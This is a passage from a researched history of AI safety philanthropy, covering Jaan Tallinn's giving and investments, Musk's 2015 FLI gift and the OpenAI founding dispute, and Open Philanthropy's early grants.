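The choice of recommenders probably matters more than the software. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panelists, who included Scott Alexander, a blogger who became known partly through LessWrong, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours. In the second round of 2021, most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) shows that about $29 million of the $34 million the fund recommended that year went to work on AI.

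Tallinn therefore shares control of the agenda with the people he pays to tell him what to fund. Some of them come from the rationalist community, where he learned about AI risk. If his money has narrowed the field, it has probably done so by reinforcing beliefs that the community already held. The fairness panel, which directed $170,000 to a laboratory at Cornell University that studies responsible AI, has slightly widened the range of work he funds. The separate rounds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for 2026 may also widen it, with $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

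### How much he gives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for each round up to 2024. The table shows these totals summed by year, along with the fund's later figures.

| Year | Total from the fund's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
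| 2025 | $34.9 million expected |
| 2026 | $20 million to $40 million planned |

These figures are only a rough guide to Tallinn's own giving. They include some money from other people, such as Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) names as a second funder of one round, and they leave out grants that Tallinn made by other routes. Tallinn reported making $22 million in grants in 2021 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*) and $51 million in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025). The 2024 total was about twice what the fund's rounds distributed that year.

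Tallinn pledged that in each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times the lowest price that ether, a cryptocurrency, reached that year. That minimum was $14.4 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2024. He kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so the pledge let his giving rise and fall with his fortune. It also meant that the minimum some AI safety groups could hope for from one of their main donors depended on a volatile market.

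### DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn had a different rationale for his investments than for his gifts. He put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including AI companies whose work he thought was dangerous. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care". Like Thiel, he was an early investor in DeepMind, and he sat on its board. Kahn also calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but according to Semafor's more detailed account, he offered to fund its safety research and ended up investing nothing.

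He was more important to Anthropic. He had met Dario Amodei, one of its founders, through MIRI, and got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. In 2021, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in total. He was glad that a company focused on safety would exist, but even then he also thought of it as "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the whole industry.

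Under the counterfactual test, the idea of displacing careless money depends heavily on the investor's influence over the company. If Tallinn only takes another investor's place, the company ends up with the same amount of money and builds much the same systems, so his investment does good only if he can influence the company in ways the other investor would not have. If he doesn't take another investor's place, he has added money to a race he fears.

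Tallinn gave up the chance of a seat on Anthropic's board and argued that it should go to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone there who shared his worries. In 2023, FLI organised an open letter asking the industry to pause new research for six months. None of the AI laboratories Tallinn had funded signed it, and Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, and he complained that people in the industry were privately concerned but publicly avoided doing anything about it.

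A refusal to sign one letter is weak evidence that Tallinn had no influence. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, and said it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he could not name a case in which his investment had made a company slow down against its own judgment. By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train new models, and he wasn't sure anybody should be building such systems.

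His money has since gone to several groups that warn about AI or campaign for limits on it. In 2025, his fund recommended $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI; $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the American public and lobbies for regulation; and $1.1 million for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. These grants suggest that he was willing to fund outside pressure on an industry he had tried to influence as an investor. Because the recommenders had a large say in the grants, though, they don't prove that Tallinn had settled on a new plan.

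### The field without Tallinn

The Cambridge centre is the institution most likely to have depended on Tallinn. Rees had been worried about such risks for nine years without founding a centre, and Price traces his own interest to Tallinn. Someone might have started one at Cambridge later, but there is no sign that anyone was about to in 2012. Tallinn brought a founder's interest in the subject as well as the first money, so another donor probably could not have replaced him just by giving the same amount.

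The centre also shows how Tallinn helped the field gain academic standing. He won over Price because he was a successful engineer who believed the arguments, and Price had the position to present them to other academics. This effect cannot be measured, but it probably did not require much money. Karnofsky's interest in hearing from Tallinn in 2011 also suggests that his influence did not depend only on his donations.

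His largest gifts are harder to assess because he made them after the field had attracted other donors. Their importance also changed from year to year. In late 2021, the recommenders had trouble finding enough good projects. Any one of them, given control of the whole $9.6 million budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, so additional money from Tallinn made relatively little difference then. By early 2025, he was describing the fund's money as "ridiculously contested" and had begun offering matching pledges to help applicants raise money elsewhere. A group he turned down in 2025 was therefore more likely to go unfunded than one he turned down in 2021.

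## Elon Musk, the 2015 research grants and OpenAI

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, welcomed the gift and noted that Musk was already one of its advisers (CSER, 2015). That December, he helped to found OpenAI.

There are two separate claims about what Musk did for AI safety: that his name and money made the subject respectable, and that he founded OpenAI as a safety project. He could deserve credit for either without the other, and the second would make him a creator of the field only if founding OpenAI helped to create it.

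### What Musk took from Bostrom

In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom argues in the book that people may be unable to correct a system far more capable than themselves once it is running, so they need to work out how to control it before building it. Musk brought this warning to a much larger audience than Bostrom had, but did not add to the argument.

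It is uncertain how much Bostrom's book changed Musk's mind. At the 2026 trial over OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people (WYSU, 2026). Molo had an interest in making his client's concern look long-standing. If Molo was right, Bostrom gave Musk better reasons for a fear he already had, and perhaps made it seem more urgent.

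Some of the attention that Musk attracted was unhelpful. In 2014 he spent an hour on stage at MIT, mostly discussing space exploration. At the end a student asked him about AI, and he said in his answer that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Max Tegmark, who led FLI, complained in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that most of the media reported only those words. He writes that journalists were unintentionally working against him, because they emphasised disagreement while he was trying to build a consensus (quoted in Huang, 2025, *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503*).

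Tegmark blamed the journalists, not Musk. But talk of demons is unlikely to have reassured computer scientists who already suspected that AI risk was science fiction. Musk was only one of several reasons for the new interest. *Timeline of AI safety* also lists the physicist Stephen Hawking, the film *Ex Machina* and Bostrom's book for 2014.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Puerto Rico conference probably did more than Musk's warnings to improve AI safety's standing among researchers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, including economists, lawyers, and AI researchers from universities and companies. It excluded journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). FLI did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to a LessWrong post,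 *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* (2015).

Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Life 3.0*, he hoped that participants would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once. The programme made this easier because it did not depend on believing in superintelligence. Bostrom spoke about the safety of superintelligent systems, but another Oxford researcher, Michael Osborne, spoke about automation and jobs.

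Shortly afterwards, FLI published an open letter along with a document setting out research priorities. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute credits the first drafts to Stuart Russell, the textbook author, with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. It collected more than 8,600 signatures, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

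Musk attended the conference and signed the letter, but he did not pay for the conference. The annual report thanks Tallinn for funding it "single handedly". A wealthy donor therefore did fund the landmark event in AI safety's rise to respectability, but Musk was the donor the press made famous.

Musk's $10 million gift came out of the same meeting. Tegmark writes in his book that he asked Musk for money when FLI was new and Musk agreed. He calls the announcement of the gift the climax of the conference. The public learned of it on 15 January from a statement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said, adding that he agreed with them.

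FLI later said that seeing such widespread agreement led Musk to fund the programme (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). This can't be the whole explanation if Tegmark had asked him earlier and Musk had promised the money before the letter became public. He may have been waiting for a sign that serious researchers would take part.

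In either case, Musk was responding to an initiative others had started. He explained his giving by saying that he was following respected researchers, which weakens the claim that he made AI safety respectable. His fame then helped publicize their agreement, and his money allowed some of them to act on it.

### The grant competition

FLI gave out much of the gift through an open competition. Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners. It planned to give them about $7 million.

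According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for this round, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use only the first year's money, so FLI could not have spent its full budget if it chose any short projects.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which solved this problem and paid for proposals that the reviewers liked but could not otherwise fund. It also helped some applicants spread their budgets over more years. Musk supplied about five-sixths of the money for the round.

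The annual report lists every award. The table adds them up by type.

| Type of award | Number | Total | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 32 | $4.76 million | $342,727 to Stuart Russell at Berkeley |
| Research centre | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom at Oxford |
| Conference or education | 4 | $0.45 million | $180,000 to Wendell Wallach at Yale |

These awards total $6.7 million. The Future of Life Institute gives a total of $7.1 million elsewhere in the same report, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The differences are too small to matter here, and some budgets may have changed after the announcement.

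Most of the research projects were at universities, and several winners held high positions in their profession. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso was a past president. Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich's project aimed to help AI systems notice when they met something their designers had not foreseen, and Veloso's aimed to make them explain their decisions to people. Other winners studied autonomous weapons, financial markets and the effect of AI on the economy, and most of the funded work did not require any opinion on human extinction.

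A good deal of the money nonetheless went to people earlier donors had supported. Bostrom's award was for a centre that his institute would run with Tallinn's institute in Cambridge. The University of Oxford put the award at £1 million and expected it to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of AI smarter than people (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). MIRI received two awards totalling $299,310. Together, Bostrom and MIRI got more than a quarter of the total grant money.

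One of MIRI's awards gave Musk's money to AI Impacts, an existing project that studied when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, said that the $49,310 would pay for another year of work and, together with a smaller grant from Bostrom's institute, support one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Tegmark told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2015), that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and that the competition was the first investment in managing it wisely. That is wrong if taken literally, because Thiel and Tallinn had been funding such work for years. Open Philanthropy made the narrower and more plausible claim that the competition's grants were the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety.

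### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that recipients had by then published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Staff also tried to judge which projects had mattered, but they had not studied any in depth and had little confidence in their ratings.

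By their estimates, the competition mattered most for a minority of its winners. They thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more seemed promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition. They were less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have happened anyway. Another eight awards went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were fairly likely to do similar work without the money.

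The staff had also grown more worried about relabelling, in which a researcher describes ordinary work as safety research to win a grant. Counting papers can't show how often this happened. If a computer scientist had already planned three papers on checking software for errors and then wrote them with FLI's money, the field would appear to have gained three papers and a new member, although his research hadn't changed.

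The competition also missed some of the most important AI work of the time. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants were small. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

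Nobody seems to have tracked systematically whether the grant recipients stayed in the field. Some clearly did. Russell became one of its best-known academic advocates, and Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 while at Berkeley, went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But both were interested in AI safety before the competition began, so their careers are poor evidence that the grants drew people in. Russell had helped to write the research priorities on which the competition was based, and Christiano had already worked with MIRI's researchers. A better test would be to count the computer scientists who first took up safety in 2015 and continued after the grants ended.

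The competition may also have influenced people who did not receive grants. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy on the applications and joined the review panel. He supported 11 proposals that he feared would be rejected early. Ten reached the second round and four won funding. Open Philanthropy thought taking part might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but was not confident of this.

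The open letter had some wider effects that did not depend on Musk's money. Partly because of the letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, contacted Russell. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. If academics could win government grants for safety research, the field would no longer depend entirely on wealthy donors.

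Without Musk, the conference would still have happened, since Tallinn paid for it, and many of the same people would probably have signed the letter. Academics might have waited longer for money. Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and was ready to give more than $1 million within months, so it might have funded a smaller competition by itself, though the conference and Musk's gift may have encouraged it to move so quickly. There is therefore a good case that Musk paid for the field's first large expansion into universities, but a weaker case that he made the field respectable.

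### Who founded OpenAI

Musk's own claims about OpenAI are much bolder. He testified in 2026, "I came up with the idea, the name," according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He also said he had recruited the key people, taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding. The recruits he named included Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI.

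Musk gave safety as his motive. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes a story he has often told, in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI that might be sentient. Musk said OpenAI would not exist without that remark. He argued that the people building such powerful systems should not have to earn money for investors.

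Sam Altman also has a strong claim to the idea, based on emails from 2015. On 25 May, he asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Musk may have had similar thoughts before then, but it was Altman who proposed the project in this exchange.

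The idea of a rival to Google and DeepMind seems to have come from several people who shared the same worry, though Musk leaves most of them out of his version. According to Hagey, Altman's conversations with Thiel about DeepMind helped prepare the way for OpenAI. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also reportedly told Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, couldn't be trusted with AI as capable as people.

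OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on Musk's motives rather than on who had first thought of OpenAI. William Savitt, who led the cross-examination, argued that Musk was at least as interested in profit as the people he was suing. He asked about emails, written before OpenAI existed, in which Musk considered whether it should be an ordinary for-profit company. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* that Musk acknowledged having once sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. Musk said that other shareholders would have diluted his control over time, but OpenAI maintained that he had given no assurance of this.

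Savitt also showed the jury that Musk, while on OpenAI's board, had helped Tesla hire the scientist Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. This complicates Musk's picture of himself as OpenAI's patron, though it does not disprove that he recruited key people at the beginning.

The evidence that Musk wanted control does not show that he was insincere about safety. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who trusts himself more than he trusts others, has a reason to want control. The same person may also enjoy power or want money, and it is hard to tell from the emails which of these motives drove Musk.

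Brockman, another of the founders, also talked about safety. In a 2018 email to Musk, he argued for putting more effort into the problem of controlling AI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Safety can fairly be called one of OpenAI's founding purposes. But the founders also intended from the start to build very capable AI, which set OpenAI apart from the organisations that Musk had supported through FLI.

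### What Musk pledged and what he paid

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that Musk and other backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had proposed announcing that figure and had promised to cover whatever the others did not provide, according to emails that OpenAI later released.

Musk gave less than 5% of the $1 billion on any of the reported figures. Ortutay gives about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, and most accounts of the 2026 trial use the same figure. Earlier reports gave higher figures, with Fortune (2025) reporting around $45 million and Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) giving more than $44 million in its account of a court ruling. These may include later contributions, since Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* dates his last one to four years before he sued in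 2024.

The $38 million also conflicts with Musk's statement that he provided all the initial funding. He contended in his lawsuit that it was roughly 60% of OpenAI's early funding. If so, others gave about $25 million in the same period. He may have meant only the first payments, but he was not the only funder over the whole early period. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million was almost as large as Musk's total by then.

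Even so, 60% is more than Thiel seems to have contributed to the Singularity Institute's income in 2010. Without Musk, OpenAI would have had to start smaller or find another rich backer. It might well have found one, since its founders had good connections and investors were already interested in AI. But Musk's fame and his promise to make up any shortfall could have reassured researchers who were giving up secure jobs, and that reassurance would have been harder to replace than $38 million.

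### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not establish whose account of the founding was right. The nine jurors had only an advisory role, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed Musk's claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

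The decision depended only on whether Musk had sued in time. The law limits how long people have to sue after a harm, and the limit differed for each of his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. It answered only questions about timing on its verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

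So the jury did not decide whether Musk had the idea for OpenAI, whether his gifts created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had broken a promise to him, and its verdict is not evidence for either side's account of the founding. In March 2025, when the judge refused to block OpenAI's plans before the trial, she said that early emails conveyed "altruistic motives" but called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a trust.

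Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In July, International Business Times still quoted only his promise to appeal. It did report that a Ninth Circuit appeal was under way, but in a different case, in which his company xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

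### From OpenAI to AI safety

Even if a court accepted everything Musk said about OpenAI, he would not have founded the field of AI safety, because OpenAI could only have helped to enlarge a field that already existed. OpenAI began 15 years after the Singularity Institute and more than a year after *Superintelligence* came out. When it launched, FLI had already chosen the 37 winners of its competition.

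OpenAI helped create the AI safety field in a limited way. It hired alignment researchers, including Christiano and Amodei, and as a well-known laboratory that treated safety as part of its work, it gave the subject some standing among engineers. *Timeline of AI safety* counts OpenAI's founding among the ways AI safety became more mainstream in 2015. But most of Musk's $38 million presumably paid for building AI. He gave nearly four times as much to OpenAI as he had promised to FLI, so his total giving is a poor measure of how much safety research he funded.

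OpenAI's later success probably enlarged the field too, because its products made powerful AI seem less remote. But it would be strange to credit Musk for that growth, just as it would be strange to credit a chemical company's founder with creating toxicology because universities may hire more toxicologists in response to its dangerous product.

In an online discussion, William Kiely considered the opposite claim, that the AI safety community had in effect created OpenAI through Musk. He disagreed at first, but then reasoned that Musk had come to see AI as enormously important largely because of Bostrom and the community, and that this had helped make him receptive when Altman and Brockman warned him about Hassabis.

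That would show only that the community had influenced Musk. Kiely thought the community itself could be said to have created OpenAI only if Musk belonged to it and was acting on its behalf. He found some support for this in *Life 3.0*, in which Tegmark presented the founding of OpenAI as good news. Kiely concluded that if someone as prominent as Tegmark approved of it, the claim was "true enough", although he added that the community was not a monolith.

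The approval is the weakest part of his argument. Tegmark was writing in 2017, when OpenAI already existed, so his praise does not show that he helped bring it about. He was also only one member of a community that disagreed about many things. Musk did not behave much like that community's representative. He chose his own partners, sought control of the company, and did not need anyone's permission to spend his own money.

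The more modest claim, that the community influenced OpenAI's founding, is much easier to defend. It also reverses the usual story, in which rich donors shape the field. If Bostrom's book helped persuade Musk that AI was dangerous, then Bostrom influenced how Musk spent his money before Musk had funded any of Bostrom's work. Musk's share of the $1.5 million for Bostrom came about a year after the book.

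Kiely also doubted that the community's influence had been necessary. AI was going to become important whether or not anybody warned about it, and in a market economy several companies would probably have competed to build it. Their founders would have believed they had good reasons, such as preventing a monopoly. So a rival to DeepMind would probably have appeared anyway, though perhaps at a different time, and somebody might have needed a different argument to persuade a billionaire like Musk to pay for it.

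The argument seems right that a rival would have appeared anyway, since Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already investing in AI and the commercial rewards were becoming easier to see. It is much less clear what kind of rival it would have been. A company whose founders had never read Bostrom might not have started as a nonprofit or hired people to work on alignment. The counterfactual is also hard to work out because, if Hagey is right about Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's beginnings, DeepMind itself might have been different without the community.

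If Kiely is right, Musk may have been necessary to OpenAI without having much effect on whether companies would race to build powerful AI. He would deserve less blame for the race than his critics suggest, but also less credit for trying to make it safer. The strongest remaining evidence for his effect on AI safety would be the 2015 grants, which cost him much less and which he hardly mentions when he tells the story of OpenAI.

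## Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy did not start the AI safety field, although one 2026 history calls it "the donor that started it all". Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates Open Philanthropy's first large AI safety grant to August 2015, seven months after Musk's gift to FLI and 15 years after the Singularity Institute began. The 2026 history also makes the narrower claim that Open Philanthropy started the field's "institutionalization". That claim is worth examining because Moskovitz and Tuna's money paid for far more AI safety work than Thiel's or Musk's.

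The donor's identity is also less obvious. Moskovitz made the fortune, Tuna has led the giving since 2011, and staff run for years by Holden Karnofsky chose most of the grants.

### From the fortune to the grant

Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* until 2011, when she left to work on the couple's philanthropy full-time. She spent a year interviewing experts, many of whom told her to support causes she felt passionate about. According to Forbes India, she ignored this advice because she thought donors from rich and healthy backgrounds who followed their passions would miss the people who most needed help. She settled on three criteria: how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether a donor could make progress. The second criterion can favor strange and unpopular causes.

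The couple launched a private foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and began working with GiveWell to find causes. The two organizations named their joint project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it separated from GiveWell in 2017. Good Ventures holds and pays out the money, while Open Philanthropy's staff do the research and recommend grants. Some of the money also passes through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest how to spend the money. In late 2025, Good Ventures had about $10 billion, and Moskovitz personally had another $11 billion.

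Almost all the couple's grants start as staff recommendations. Tuna chairs the grantmaker and meets its chief executive, Alexander Berger, every week, but she doesn't usually talk to the groups that receive the money.

The couple take a larger part in deciding how much each cause gets. Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that he, Tuna and two others had always made one decision together, which was apparently how much of the budget should go to reducing existential risk. He thought at the time that they were spending too little on it.

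They can also refuse a grant. Moskovitz described his vote on the grantmaker's board as "non-controlling" and said he would be happy to leave the board. He attributed his apparent power to the lack of other donors, which left staff with nobody else to take an unusual proposal to. His description of the formal position is fair, but it makes little difference to an applicant, who gets no money if the only available donor refuses, whatever votes that donor has.

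He added that he wanted "agency over our grants". He had deferred to the staff for a long time, until he grew tired of discovering that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, an area the staff had hoped to explore. Moskovitz worried that such research would make people think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios", in which a machine becomes dangerous by becoming conscious. He later took back part of this comment, saying that readers had misunderstood it.

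So the couple decide roughly how much money AI safety receives, the staff choose most of the recipients, and the couple occasionally rule something out.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk from people around the Singularity Institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still thought the institute was a poor choice for donors. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit.

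Tallinn tried to persuade Karnofsky in 2011. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted a leading AI developer at Google who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky. He also hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and this and similar conversations left him more confident in an objection of his own.

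Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, based this objection on a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and the person decides what to do. Google Maps is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no reason to trick a driver into taking it. Karnofsky thought very advanced AI could probably work the same way and would then be much safer. He complained that the institute had ignored this possibility.

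Karnofsky also put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute switched on an AI it had designed to be friendly, even if it had written a formal argument that the design was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding money than by giving it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

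Karnofsky rejected the institute, but in the same post he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He later changed his mind about whether the institute's arguments were sound, and above all about what the silence of experts meant.

He explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that if few AI researchers endorsed the institute's views, they must have strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014 he had said publicly that he guessed more work on it would be useful.

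Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then had a much better reception than Karnofsky had expected. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully, so he predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them seemed to use his argument about tools.

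Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also made him suspect that agents might be easier to build than tools. He came to think better of MIRI and of effective altruists in general. By early 2015 he believed that no academic field had real expertise in AI risk, and that it was not clear that anyone had thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

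Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, says that his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up the cause. His account is a recollection, but his posts from 2010 and 2012 and the guess from 2014 broadly support it.

Donors had helped make the cause respectable before Open Philanthropy spent anything. Tallinn paid for the conference, and he and Thiel had both supported MIRI while it developed and spread its arguments. Between 2012 and 2015, those arguments changed less than scientists' and public figures' responses to them. In this case, at least, respectability came first and helped attract the largest fortune. Karnofsky does not mention Moskovitz or Tuna among the people who changed his view of AI, so there is little reason to think he adopted the cause to please them.

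### The first grants

Musk's gift to FLI nearly deterred Karnofsky from funding AI safety. In 2015, just as he came to see the field's importance, he wondered whether the gift and the attention that followed Bostrom's book meant it was no longer neglected. To find out, Open Philanthropy decided to study FLI's grant competition closely before adding money of its own. It also hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, to survey the field.

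In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy described AI safety research as a "nascent field", which suggests that its staff thought they were joining an existing field. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the line for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though FLI might still have paid for some of them by giving other winners less. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well. It thought the competition had made safety research seem more legitimate and had prompted researchers in nearby subjects to consider it, but that the effect of its own money on these benefits was "probably relatively small". Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought it had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

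Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety soon grew. The table shows the 2026 history's totals, with one large grant from each year.

| Year | Total | A large grant that year | Grant as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | FLI, $1.186 million | Nearly all |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Russell's centre at Berkeley, $5.5 million | 84% |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million | 69% |
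| 2021 | $81.7 million | Redwood Research, $9.4 million | 12% |

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the 2015 grant at the same figure. It lists several smaller gifts to FLI under global catastrophic risks in general, so the totals may leave out some money that helped AI safety. They may also include money that did little for it, because most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on making AI more capable and Open Philanthropy did not restrict its OpenAI grant to safety. Without that grant, the 2017 total would be $13.2 million, about twice the figure for 2016.

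This was still a small part of the couple's giving. Karnofsky said at an event in San Francisco that donors had given more than $100 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Technical AI safety received $6.56 million, less than 7% of that money. But this was more in one year than the roughly $6 million of Musk's money that FLI had planned to award over three years.

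### Two university centres

The Berkeley grant helped to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, led by Russell, in 2016. Its researchers, from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, were to study how to make AI systems act in line with human values. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, also contributed.

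Russell's support for Bostrom's argument had helped persuade Karnofsky that the subject was serious, and Open Philanthropy then paid Russell to build a centre for studying it. The grant was 16 times as large as his award in FLI's competition, which had been the largest for a research project. Russell would probably have kept writing about AI safety without the grant, but it seems less likely that he could have brought together researchers from three universities with only the FLI award.

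In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. This was more than it had spent on technical safety from 2015 to 2017. Open Philanthropy can reasonably be credited with helping to found both this centre and the one at Berkeley, because it funded them from the start. But Russell brought the Berkeley centre a research programme and a reputation that no donor could have supplied.

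### The OpenAI grant

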